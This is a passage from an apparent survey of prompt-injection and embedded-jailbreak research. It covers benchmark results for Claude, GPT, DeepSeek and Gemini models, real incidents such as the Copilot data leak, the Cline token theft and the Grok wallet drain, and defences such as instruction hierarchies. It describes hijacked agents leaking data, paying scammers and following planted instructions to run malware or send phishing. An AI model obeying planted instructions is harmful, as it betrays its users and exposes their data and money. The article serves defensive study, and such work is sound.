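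CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on some of AgentDojo's office tasks and tested them on others they had held back. The strongest succeeded 81% of the time. The attacks also worked in the banking, travel and team chat environments, which they weren't designed for, so an attacker may not need to know much about the setting. CAISI doesn't report trying them on other models, so it's unclear whether they exploited a weakness specific to this model or were better attacks in general.

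CAISI also added three attack goals beyond AgentDojo's own: making the agent download and run a program from an untrusted address, send all of the user's cloud files to a stranger, and send personalised phishing emails to everyone the user was meeting. The agent frequently followed the planted instructions for all three.

These goals are closer to what a model should refuse from its user, and CAISI's results varied widely by goal. The average success rate was 57% across five goals, which ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing files and demanding a ransom for them. Running the malicious program was among the goals that succeeded often, while the theft and ransom rarely did. The model may have refused to take part in extortion, or the agent may have failed because the task was long. It had to find the five largest files, email them, delete the originals and the sent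 message, and then write the ransom demand. Testing the same five requests when they came from the user would have helped to separate the two explanations.

When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. The rise was limited, as in the repeated-attempt tests described earlier, probably because attacks aimed at some goals failed on nearly every try.

A June 2026 assessment by Hofer and colleagues tested whether programs could write such attacks without people. It used 80 pairs of tasks and goals from AgentDojo and adapted two existing jailbreak methods. The first needs access to the target model's internals and adjusts the planted text piece by piece. The second has another language model write an attack, observe how the agent reacts, and try again. On Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, the first method succeeded 24.1% of the time and the second 45.2%.

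The second method worked better when a more capable model wrote the attacks, though some models with strong safety training refused to write any. Attack texts that a program had optimised over many tasks worked as well as those it had tailored to one, so an attacker doesn't have to guess what the user will ask for. But texts that a program had developed on small open-weight models did not work on GPT-5. To attack a leading model this way, an attacker apparently has to develop the texts on that model or one much like it.

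The goals come from AgentDojo, so even the 45.2% figure mostly measures diversion. Methods invented to defeat refusals can evidently also change whose instructions an agent follows, but these tests don't show them doing both at once.

### Hijacking and jailbreaking in one evaluation

CAISI's 2025 evaluation tested models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek against both planted instructions and direct jailbreaks. Agents running on R1-0528, which CAISI considered DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious planted instructions as agents running on the leading US models it tested. Besides the phishing and malware mentioned earlier, hijacked agents gave away login details in simulated environments. In a separate test, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious user requests that used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the US models.

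On both tests, the DeepSeek model was roughly 12 times as likely to fail. This suggests that a developer who invests little in one kind of robustness also invests little in the other. The results don't show which method is more likely to work against a given model, because the two tests had different goals and used different attacks.

An embedded jailbreak would add little to what a user can already get from a model that complies with 94% of jailbroken requests.

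### Direct requests and planted attacks on Claude

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. It reports results for coding and for computer use, where the agent operates a screen. The table shows how often each version failed to refuse a direct malicious request and how often a single planted attack succeeded. Lower rates are better.

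| Model | Coding: direct request not refused | Coding: planted, older attacker | Coding: planted, newer attacker | Computer use: direct request not refused | Computer use: planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 / Mythos 5.1 | 9.7% | 9.3% | 56.9% | 14.3% | 0.07% |
| Fable 5 / Mythos 5 | 9.3% | 9.7% | 86.9% | 14.3% | 2.5% |
| Opus 5 | 16.4% | 2.7% | 90.9% | 6.3% | 0.2% |
| Sonnet 5 | 9.3% | 0.3% | 19.5% | 15.3% | 2.3% |

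In the coding test, Anthropic ran 61 malicious requests, for things such as malware and covert monitoring software, ten times each. The computer-use test had 112 tasks involving surveillance, harmful content and large-scale abuse. The user requests in both tests contained no jailbreaks, so the card has no results for direct jailbreaks of agents to compare with those for planted attacks.

The planted attacks came from Shade, an automated attacker built by Gray Swan. Shade had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios and 14 computer-use scenarios. Gray Swan trained the coding attackers on the same 40 scenarios used in the test. The newer version trained for longer and on more varied attacks. In the table, the models had extended reasoning on for the planted attacks and ran without Anthropic's injection detectors.

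In computer use, direct requests succeeded more often than planted attacks against every model. For Fable 5.1, a direct request was about 200 times as likely to work on a single attempt. In coding, the order depended on the attacker. Sonnet 5 failed to refuse 9.3% of direct requests, while planted attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time with the older attacker and 19.5% with the newer one. The same model can therefore seem more vulnerable to its user or to third parties depending on how much effort Gray Swan put into the planted attacks. Nobody tried to make the direct requests more effective.

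The number of attempts also complicates the comparison. With 200 tries, planted attacks succeeded at least once in 2 of the 14 computer-use scenarios (14.3%) for Fable 5.1. By coincidence, the model failed to refuse the same share of direct requests. An attacker with direct access to the model would do much better to ask directly if they had only one try, but the choice might not matter to them if they had 200.

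The tests also used different acts for the two routes. A planted attack counts as successful whether or not the model would refuse the same instruction from its user.

### The older model that answered

The direct and planted figures for Fable 5.1 are also hard to compare because an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered some of the requests. Anthropic's classifiers, programs that screen requests for dangerous content, can pass a request to Opus 4.8 when they detect something related to hacking. Anthropic left this mechanism on for the planted attacks and off for the direct requests. In the coding test with the older attacker, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1, so the direct and planted coding results in that row mostly describe different models.

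No attack succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, or in the 2,826 it answered itself against the newer attacker. The classifiers had removed the requests that looked most like hacking, so these weren't a random sample. In a random sample, zero successes in 2,826 would put the true rate below about 0.1%. Fable 5.1 may be very hard to attack, but in this test it mostly didn't face the attacks needed to show that.

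Opus 4.8 did much worse. In the newer attacker's test, it answered about 64% of requests and accounted for all the successful attacks. The overall success rate was 56.9%, which implies that nearly nine in ten attacks on Opus 4.8 worked. A safeguard against direct misuse had handed suspicious material to this weaker model, making the product easier to attack with planted text. Anthropic acknowledges the problem and is working on how its classifiers interact. Switching on its injection detectors reduced the overall success rate to 12.8%.

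Sonnet 5 gives a cleaner comparison because none of its requests went to another model in the older attacker's test. Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 both refused 90.7% of malicious coding requests. But the newer attacker succeeded far less often against Sonnet 5 than against Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 with more safeguards. At least across these few models, a developer can't infer how well a model resists planted instructions from how often it refuses its user.

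Without extended reasoning, Sonnet 5 followed 40.3% of the newer attacker's instructions, about twice its rate with reasoning. Some older figures on the effect of reasoning are unreliable, because Gray Swan found that its "without thinking" runs on Claude 5 models had allowed the models to reason.

### What a 1% score leaves out

Fable 5.1 resisted almost all attacks on a different test, the benchmark that Gray Swan built from its competitions. By September 2026, the benchmark had 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 0.1% of single attempts and in 1.0% of cases within 15 attempts. With the same number of attempts, attacks succeeded in 9.2% of cases against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and in 24% to 53% of cases against most others. The Claude models now ran with the classifiers described above, though still without injection detectors.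 The earlier caution about comparing developers on this benchmark still applies.

People had already used this benchmark's attacks on other models. In its coding scenarios, Fable 5.1 failed in only 0.3% of cases within 15 attempts, although the newer version of Shade succeeded against it in 56.9% of single attempts at coding tasks. When Opus 4.8 stood in for Fable 5.1, attackers succeeded once in 1,653 runs of the benchmark, but in about 10% of attempts with the older version of Shade and almost 90% with the newer one. The scenarios differed, and an attacker trained on the test scenarios has an advantage that real attackers probably lack. Still, the gap is wider than the one CAISI found in 2025, so reused attacks remain a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do.

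Benchmark scores also change when the model stays the same. In July 2026, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quoted Anthropic's attack success rate for Opus 5 as 2.0% within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. On 1 September, less than six weeks after releasing Opus 5, Anthropic reported 4.8% for the same model. By then, Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the benchmark and begun to report results with the older model as a fallback. It found no sign that the fallback raised the success rate here, so the new test material probably explains most of the difference. Comparing Fable 5.1's 1.0% with Opus 5's July score would therefore understate how much more resistant Fable 5.1 is to these attacks.

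The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. But in Anthropic's September browser test, which had 110 scenarios and ten attempts at each, attacks succeeded in seven scenarios when Opus 5 ran without extra safeguards and in none when it ran with them. Sonnet 5 again did best without safeguards, failing in two scenarios.

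Many of the harms in Gray Swan's benchmark, such as destroyed files and unintended payments, also come from actions that a user could legitimately request. Fable 5.1's 1.0% result suggests that the model resists hijacking, but it's much weaker evidence about whether the model would refuse a planted request for, say, a threatening letter.

### A model that got better at one and worse at the other

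Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports diverging results on resisting prompt injection and refusing malicious requests. Opus 5.5 did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in the card. As an agent without production safeguards, however, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models Anthropic compared. It was also the most willing to help with legitimate security work, which may partly explain the low refusal rate, because a model that more readily helps defenders with hacking tools will sometimes help an attacker.

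Much of Opus 5.5's resistance to planted instructions probably comes from recognising that an instruction isn't its user's. If the resistance came mainly from refusing harmful acts, the model's lower refusal rate should have led it to follow more planted instructions, and it didn't. Recognising planted instructions protects against both diversion and embedded jailbreaks, but a model that seldom refuses its user is more likely to carry out an embedded jailbreak that it mistakes for the user's words.

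Consistent with this explanation, the same card reports that Opus 5.5 was more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in one setting. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) identifies that setting as text that users paste into the conversation. A worker who copies a stranger's email into a chat window puts outside content inside a user message, where the label doesn't mark it as untrusted. Perhaps Opus 5.5 learned to distrust tool results in particular, but not to recognize a stranger's words wherever they appear. That would differ from the four open-weight models Ye and colleagues tested, on which labels had little effect. Confirming it would require a test with identical text in user messages and tool results.

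Anthropic released Fable 5.2, the successor to Fable 5.1, on 9 November 2026 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Its system card again treats malicious use and prompt injection separately, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The percentages for Fable 5.1 may not apply to the newer model, since a change to the classifiers alone could alter them considerably.

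### OpenAI and Google

In October, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reported OpenAI's published results for the model, which withstood direct injection 99.99% of the time and indirect injection 97.13% of the time. Judging by the failure rates of 0.01% and 2.87%, planting an instruction would seem to be nearly 300 times as effective as typing it.

But OpenAI's test of direct injection concerns the instruction hierarchy, which ranks an operator's instructions above a user's. Hofer and colleagues define a direct injection as a user's message that overrides the operator's standing instructions. This can happen without a harmful request, as when a user persuades a shop's assistant to discuss a topic the shop has ruled out. The 99.99% therefore doesn't measure resistance to direct jailbreaks, and comparing the two figures can't show whether an embedded jailbreak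 works better than a typed one. The 99.99% is also for GPT-6 Sol, and results for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, could differ.

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (July 2026) stated that the company's latest models had "saturated" the commonly used robustness tests, scoring too high for the tests to show differences between them. OpenAI trained an automated attacker, also called GPT-Red, to find weaknesses those tests missed. The Gray Swan results from the same month suggest that saturated tests can miss substantial weaknesses. Attackers broke through GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 attempts in 20.0% of cases, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5.5.

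Google has disclosed less. VentureBeat noted in early 2026 that the model card for Gemini 3 described improvements over earlier models but gave no absolute success rates. A relative improvement can't be compared with a jailbreak result, because halving a 60% success rate leaves a much greater risk than halving a 2% rate.

Some outside evidence on Gemini 4 comes from *FrontierBreach*, the security firm PromptArmor's benchmark of long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor says it is the only known benchmark in which any attack has succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon. This suggests that the model is resistant to attack as well as that PromptArmor's attacks are strong, although it also matters how hard others had tried. The company has a commercial interest in showing that leading models are vulnerable. Its attackers' goals include ransomware, which a model should refuse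 even from its own user, as well as data theft and unauthorised changes to systems, which are harder to classify as jailbreaks.

### Other tests by security firms and the trade press

A few outside tests include attacks meant to elicit forbidden content. Reco, a security company, ran 431 tests on Claude Fable 5, delivering attacks through several routes, including tool results and poisoned memory. One of its five categories covers whether the agent can be led to produce harmful or disallowed content, which is close to what an embedded jailbreak does. Fable 5's overall risk score was 0.044, which Reco rates as low, making it the second-safest model the company had tested.

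The overall score combines forbidden content with other categories, such as leaking secrets and wasting resources. A model that never produces forbidden content but sometimes leaks data could therefore earn the same score as one that never leaks data but sometimes produces forbidden content. To learn anything about refusals, a reader would need the forbidden-content results broken down by the route the instructions took, and a run in which the user openly asks for the same content.

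*Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026), an article published in October on the trade site eSecurity Planet, presents a study of 14 models that adapts its attacks and isolates one variable at a time. This could help separate the effects of the goal, the attacker and the safeguards, which most of the comparisons above change together. But the article defines indirect prompt injection by where the instructions sit (in a document, tool result, ticket or page), so a successful attack can simply divert the agent from its task without bypassing its safety training. Many tests of this kind also come from firms that sell protection against the attacks they measure, so the study shouldn't be treated as independent evidence until it's clear who ran it and who paid for it.

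## Reports from deployed products and the open web

Competitions and benchmarks measure what attackers can do in organized tests. Reports from outside the laboratory cover what people have tried on real products, but news coverage often doesn't distinguish between three kinds of activity. Researchers attack live products to prove that a flaw exists, security teams search the web for planted instructions, and criminals sometimes succeed against people who never agreed to take part. Only two of the cases below have known victims.

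### Demonstrations on live products

The best-known demonstration concerns Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and files. In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security disclosed that one email from an outsider could make Copilot leak private data the recipient could access. The email only had to be in the mailbox when Copilot searched it to answer an ordinary question, and the recipient didn't have to click on anything. Aim had told Microsoft months earlier, and Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers before Aim published, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft said it knew of no affected customers.

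The email got past a filter Microsoft had built to catch planted instructions. Looking up a user's files and reporting their contents is Copilot's normal work, so the email didn't have to overcome a refusal.

Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had a flaw with a similar effect. According to The Hacker News' *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection Can Exfiltrate Sensitive Data Through Kiro Powers* (2026), content planted in a project could leak sensitive data once the user opened the project and sent the agent a message.

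Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four research teams that successfully attacked AI agents within ten days in July 2026. One target was Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent. This count depends on how many researchers are looking as well as on how weak the products are. A demonstration also doesn't show how often an attack succeeds, because it needs to work only once and researchers rarely publish failed attempts.

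Some vendors' examples are vague. SecurityWeek's *The Hidden Instructions That Can Hijack AI Agents* reports what it calls a real-world example from the security firm Bowbridge, in which an agent comparing suppliers' quotes recommended the most expensive one because that quote contained a hidden instruction. Bowbridge names no company, product or date, so the example could be a customer's loss or an in-house demonstration.

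### Planted instructions on the web

In *AI threats in the wild* (April 2026), Google described a search for planted instructions in Common Crawl, a public archive that saves 2–3 billion web pages a month. Google's researchers first searched for phrases typical of known injections, then used Gemini to assess whether the text was out of place on its page, and then checked the results by hand. The first step alone would not have given a useful count, because most of the pages it found were articles and teaching material about prompt injection.

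Most of the remaining instructions were not attempts at crime. Some were pranks, such as telling an AI assistant to change its tone. Others were meant to add useful context to summaries, promote the site's business over its competitors or keep AI agents away. Google found a small number of attempts to steal data, and several pages with instructions for an agent to delete the files on its user's computer. It considered the deletion attempts unlikely to work and attributed most of the malicious pages to individuals running experiments or pranks.

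The number of malicious instructions that Google's search found rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no absolute number, so the rise could be a few dozen pages or many thousands. The search also missed unfamiliar wording, most social media and anything behind a login, so it could not have found planted emails like the one in the Copilot case.

Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had published a survey of its own in March 2026. It sorted the planted instructions it had detected by what their authors wanted:

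| Aim | Share |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant output | 28.6% |
| Destroying data | 14.2% |
| Getting past AI content moderation | 9.5% |
| Keeping AI tools from using the page | 8.1% |
| Promoting a malicious site in AI answers | 8.1% |
| Unauthorised payments | 6.2% |
| Other | 24.8% |

(For content moderation, Unit 42 gives 9.5% in its text and 5.5% in its chart. The other shares add up to 90%, so 9.5% is probably right.)

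Unit 42 concluded that attackers are "actively" weaponising the technique, while Google saw low sophistication and a lot of experimenting. Their data are fairly similar, however. Unit 42's largest category is also nuisance output. Its most prominent case, first reported in December 2025, is a page selling "military glasses" at a fake discount, with 24 hidden attempts to make an AI ad reviewer approve it. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed instance in which such an attack has worked on a deployed reviewer.

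The difference is partly due to how Unit 42 rates severity. It can rarely see whether an instruction worked, so it rates each one by the harm it would cause if it did. A page with one hidden instruction to delete a database counts as "critical", even if every agent that reads the page ignores the instruction.

Unit 42 also uses "jailbreak" more loosely than is usual in this field. It assigns a jailbreak method to each of the 12 cases it describes, including one where the planted text is only an instruction to print the same word millions of times. The label refers to the text's persuasive style, so counting all 12 pages as attempts to defeat a model's refusals would greatly overstate how common embedded jailbreaks are.

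*Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, a Help Net Security article on Google's survey and one by the security firm Forcepoint, described the open web as "slowly but surely filling up" with traps for agents. Google's figures support the claim of growth, but most of what Google found would at worst annoy the person using the agent.

### Pages that ask agents for money

In early July 2026 the security firm Zscaler reported two sets of web pages built to mislead AI agents, in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. The first was fake documentation for a piece of software. An agent looking for help with a programming problem would read that it had to buy a $3 licence to fix an error, and how to pay for it. Zscaler connected the page to ten online code repositories, each promoting a similar site. The second imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency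 holdings, and contained hidden text instructing AI models to treat it as the genuine site.

Zscaler then built its own agent, gave it a payment tool with no spending limit and no real money, and ran it on 26 models. Four paid for the licence: two of Meta's Llama 3 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. To test the imitation site, Zscaler asked the models which addresses they could trust. None chose the fake when they could compare it with the real DeBank site. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when given other pages as well, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when given nothing else.

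Users can tell an agent to buy a software licence, so the payments are diversions. The models that paid may not have been obeying a stranger in any obvious sense, because the visible part of the page contained the same false claim for human programmers, and someone who believed it might also have paid. The fake DeBank site also worked, when it did, by misleading a model about which site was genuine.

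Nobody is known to have lost money to these pages through an agent. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* notes that the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but none matched the small sum the page asked for. Zscaler thinks the larger payments may come from earlier scams. The OECD's incident monitor nevertheless lists the campaigns as having caused financial losses. The summary in its *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) is AI-generated and seems to present planted instructions and a sandbox test as real thefts. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, distinguishes the planted instructions from the agents' failures, which occurred in Zscaler's own tests.

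Adding up different firms' findings can also count the same attack twice. Unit 42's March list and Zscaler's July list both include a site that tries to get agents to buy running shoes.

### Tools for sale

Criminals have begun to sell software for planting instructions that AI agents will follow. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, published in late July 2026, describes tools advertised on closed criminal forums, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. The tools produce emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages containing planted instructions, mostly aimed at stealing files or passwords. Underhill's summary of the findings, *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), notes that Proofpoint had not established that anyone was exploiting the techniques widely.

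Proofpoint calls the tools experimental and doubts whether an agent would process the instruction in one of the sample PDFs. It suspects that most criminals have had little reason to switch from deceiving people, which still works well. The advertisements are evidence of interest and perhaps demand, but sellers on criminal forums have an incentive to exaggerate what their products can do.

Proofpoint, Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks all sell protection against attacks like these. That doesn't make their findings wrong, and Proofpoint in particular is careful about what it has not seen. But each company chooses which cases to publish, and a page can serve as a good warning even if no agent ever followed its instructions.

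### Reading hidden text without obeying it

Two small tests from late 2026 show that a planted instruction can fall far short of a successful attack. Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, planted six instructions for AI readers in a fake council page about bin collections. The instructions were to claim that a paid service was free, send Saxton's configuration files to an outsider, create a new file, create a new task, run a command and launch another agent.

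Saxton then asked his home agent system about the bins from his phone, in a run set up like his scheduled jobs, and through a research agent that could run commands and send email. The software that extracts text from the page dropped two of the six instructions, so they never reached a model. The other four arrived as ordinary page text. In all three runs the model answered correctly, listed the four instructions as untrusted and carried out none of them. Saxton checked afterwards for new files, tasks, emails and agents, and found none.

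Three runs are very few, since an attack that works half the time would still fail all three in one case out of eight. The test also used a single page, and Saxton didn't try to refine the text after it failed. He uses a separate program to block risky actions rather than relying on the model's good behaviour.

Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, got a less clear-cut result with an algebra quiz. The printed quiz had five questions and an optional challenge. A second version looked identical on the page, but its file also contained text that only software would read, including a sixth question, a request for the solver to identify itself and a request involving a cryptographic signature. Howard gave each version once to Claude and once to Codex and asked for a complete answer sheet.

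Both assistants solved the invisible sixth question, but neither visibly followed the other planted requests. Claude noted that the question was not on the printed page and said it had included it for completeness. Codex solved the question even though it said it treated notes addressed to AI as content rather than instructions.

Howard acknowledges that four answer sheets are too few to estimate how often this happens. Still, the result suggests that a model may be good at spotting commands and yet let planted text change its task. The sixth question looked like part of the assistants' assigned work, much as the $3 licence looked like a step in fixing a programming error, and it didn't tell them to disobey anyone. The effect here was harmless, and both assistants told the user about it.

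### Malware and a cloud provider's error messages

Two reports from the autumn of 2026 involve planted text that real organisations or attackers put into use, though neither has a known victim. The first describes nearly the reverse of an embedded jailbreak. The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026) reported on 1 September that a hacking group had put a passage on a forbidden subject into malware it used against a target in Ukraine. According to ESET, the security company that found it, analysts often have a model examine suspicious code, and the group wanted the model to refuse when it reached the passage and never get to the malicious part.

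Here the attacker wants the safety training to make the model refuse. Training that protects against embedded jailbreaks could make this problem worse, because a model that refuses more readily would be easier to stop this way. Similar passages had appeared in June in a batch of Python software packages. The security firm Socket said then that they could cause refusals in "weak pipelines", meaning tools that feed a file to a model without marking it as untrusted. Neither company reported a case of the trick hiding malware from an analyst.

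The instructions in the second report came from a company, not a criminal. In early December, a developer in China found that error messages from Alibaba Cloud, a large provider of rented computing, contained instructions for AI agents. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), agents were instructed to provide the user's login name, email and network address, the address of the project's code, and the agent's task and operating instructions. The developer supplied none of this information, which wasn't needed for his requests.

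Alibaba Cloud confirmed that it had sent the messages. It said they were a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse, triggered by a high rate of requests, and that it would stop writing such countermeasures as prompts. This explanation doesn't fully fit the developer's tests, in which a single request was enough to trigger the behaviour. Another forum user could not reproduce it, so it's unclear how many customers received the messages. There is no sign that any agent sent the data.

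These messages are hard to classify under the usual definition of untrusted content. They came from the genuine service through its official tool, and an operator might reasonably trust such a source more than a random web page.

### Two attacks with victims

For about eight hours on 17 February 2026, anyone who installed Cline, a popular AI coding tool, got a tampered version that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent they hadn't asked for. According to the official advisory, as summarised in SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*, an unauthorised party had obtained a token, a kind of password, that let it publish new versions of Cline.

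The attacker probably got the token through another agent, which Cline's developers used to sort the problem reports that users file on the project's public page. Adnan Khan, a security researcher, had found that an attacker could take control of this agent, which had permission to run commands, through the text of a report. He published his findings on 9 February after getting no response from Cline. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traces the break-in to one such report and raises the possibility that the attacker got the idea from Khan's post.

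Cline's maintainers withdrew the tampered version, cancelled the token, released a clean version and changed how they publish new ones, according to Particle.news' *Cline CLI npm Token Compromise Pushed Tainted Release That Installed OpenClaw*. The figure in the headline of LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) is based on about 4,000 downloads. The number of people affected may be lower, because automated systems also download such packages and one person may do so several times. These people's agents did not have to read the planted text, so the whole incident would count as one success in an attack success rate.

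In the second case, an attacker stole cryptocurrency through Grok, xAI's chatbot. Grok has an account on the social network X, and a service called Bankr had automatically created a cryptocurrency wallet that this account controlled. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) recorded on 4 May 2026 that the attacker had tricked Grok and Bankr into transferring tokens worth $150,000–200,000. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that, according to Bankr, about 80% of the money has since been returned and the rest is in dispute.

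It's debatable whether this was an indirect injection. The attacker wrote to Grok in a public reply, and so was in effect its user. But Bankr, which moved the money, received what looked like an order from the account that controlled the wallet. The attacker's words reached Bankr only through Grok, an agent it trusted, as in the multi-agent attacks that Triedman and colleagues tested.

### Which cases involve a refusal

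The table sorts the cases by whether the embedded instructions diverted the model, got it to do something it would refuse to do for its own user, or weakened its refusals in general.

| Case | Evidence | Outcome sought or reached |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Demonstration | Diversion: leaked data |
| Amazon Kiro | Demonstration | Diversion: leaked data |
| Supplier's quote | Vendor's example, no named victim | Diversion: skewed advice |
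| Scam advertisement | Planted text, no known success | Unclear: approval of a scam |
| Fake software licence | Planted text, 4 of 26 models paid in a test | Diversion: payment |
| Fake DeBank site | Planted text, 2 of 26 models misled in a test | Diversion: skewed judgement |
| Malware that provokes refusals | Planted text, no known success | Diversion: abandoned analysis |
| Alibaba Cloud's messages | Planted text, no known success | Diversion: disclosed data |
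| Saxton's page | Small test, no instruction obeyed | Diversion: several kinds |
| Howard's quiz | Small test, both assistants affected | Diversion: extra work |
| Cline | Attack with victims | Unclear: access to a publishing token |
| Grok's wallet | Attack with victims | Diversion: payment |

Ten of the twelve cases are diversions, and the other two are unclear. In those two, the agent may have done something it would have refused to do for its user. A model might well refuse an open request to approve a scam or to help an outsider obtain a project's publishing token, but nobody has reported testing those requests directly on the same systems. Some of the pages in the web surveys that call for destroying data may also ask for things a model would refuse. No case involves an agent becoming more willing to help with later harmful requests.

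Embedded jailbreaks might still work in practice. Most of these attackers wanted money, data or attention, which they could get through actions the user was already allowed to take. Someone who wants a model to write forbidden content has little reason to plant a request in a stranger's mailbox, since they can try to jailbreak the model directly or download a model with weaker safety training. The attackers with the most to gain from an embedded jailbreak are those who need a particular person's agent to cause the harm, for instance by sending threats from that person's account. The recipient might then report the account's owner, and the planted text might never be found.

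## Trials of defences

Trials of defences can also show which stages of an attack matter, because disrupting an important stage makes the attack fail more often. An embedded jailbreak works only if the agent takes the planted text as an instruction and then doesn't refuse it. Most defences make one of these steps less likely, while others only limit the damage. Attack success can also fall because a defence has broken the agent, so the success rate is hard to interpret without the share of ordinary tasks that the agent still completes. Defences with strong results on fixed tests have often failed against attacks adapted to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) showed this for 12 published defences.

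### Training models to rank instructions

In 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed training models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the provider's system message has the most authority, followed by the user and then tool results. OpenAI later placed developers, who build products on its models, between the system message and the user.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) state the rule precisely in *IH-Challenge*. The allowed set starts as every response the model could give, and each role, from highest to lowest, can narrow it. If *B* is the set allowed so far and *C* is the set that satisfies the next role's instructions, the allowed set becomes *B* ∩ *C*. If *B* and *C* do not overlap, the allowed set stays *B* and the model ignores the lower-ranking instruction.

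Taken literally, this rule would let many injections through. A user who asks for a summary of an email hasn't forbidden the agent to forward it to a stranger, and the agent could do both. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) avoids this problem by also counting any action the user didn't authorise as a conflict.

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, on conflicts between higher-ranking and lower-ranking instructions. Each exercise had a high-ranking rule, such as keeping a PIN secret. A second model wrote a lower-ranking message meant to make the first model break the rule, and could test and revise it a limited number of times. A short program then checked the first model's answer. The tasks were deliberately easy, so that failures would come from ranking the instructions wrongly and not from difficulty. Some exercises penalised needless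 refusals, because a model could otherwise do well by refusing anything that mentioned a password.

The training raised the model's score from 44% to 100% on OpenAI's internal test of planted instructions, which uses fixed attacks, but only from 88% to 91% on a public test, CyberSecEval 2. Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the original and trained models on tasks like those in the training. These attackers, who refined their attempts as they went, succeeded in 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, although they made more attempts per task against the trained one. The training clearly helps against people who adapt, but much less than it does against the fixed attacks in OpenAI's test.

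The model's science and mathematics scores barely changed, but its win rate in chat against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%. A version trained without the exercises against needless refusals had slightly higher average resistance (95.7% compared with 94.1%) but was less helpful in sensitive conversations (61.3% compared with 77.3%).

Training of this kind mainly makes a model less likely to treat planted text as an instruction it should follow. Kariyappa and Suh read the written reasoning of three models to find out where ranking goes wrong. The models sometimes overlooked an instruction, ranked two instructions wrongly, or ranked them correctly but didn't act on that ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures on safety rules were mostly of this last kind. In one example, a model's reasoning included the rule against revealing an access code, but the model then revealed it. Confusion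 about who is speaking can't explain such a failure, because the model had already identified which instruction took priority. But this part of the study tested conflicts between a system message and a user, so it doesn't show how often the same failure determines whether planted text works.

### Marking content as data

Another approach takes fewer resources and doesn't change the model. The program around the model marks untrusted content, or puts boundaries around it, to indicate that the model should treat it as material to work on. Hines and colleagues proposed a version called spotlighting in 2024, which is also meant to stop the model from treating planted text as an instruction. If models judge a speaker mostly by style, as Ye and colleagues argue, marks alone should help only a little.

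Marking can make an agent less useful. *Defense Composer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested boundary marks alone on AgentDojo. The agent completed 48.3% of its users' tasks while under attack, compared with 63.8% without any defence. In another run, spotlighting altered a file's number, and the agent then asked for a file that didn't exist. Needless refusals seem to be less of a problem. *SkillShield* (2026) tested five existing defences, including marking and classifiers, on six models with 731 harmless programming tasks. No model refused a task on safety grounds, but the experiment didn't check whether the models could finish the tasks.

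Some researchers instead build the distinction between instructions and data into the model. ISE adds a learned signal to each piece of text to mark its source, and ASIDE also changes the architecture to separate instructions from data. SecAlign trains a model to prefer answers that follow the legitimate instruction over answers that follow the planted one. DefensiveTokens adds a few special tokens to the model's input.

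Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, tested whether models with these defences really treat planted text as data or just drop it. They planted harmless questions in texts that a model had to translate, edit or search. From the output, they could tell whether the model had answered the question, handled it as part of the text or left it out. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

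| Defence | Answered the question | Left it out | Handled it as text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.7% | 50.2% |
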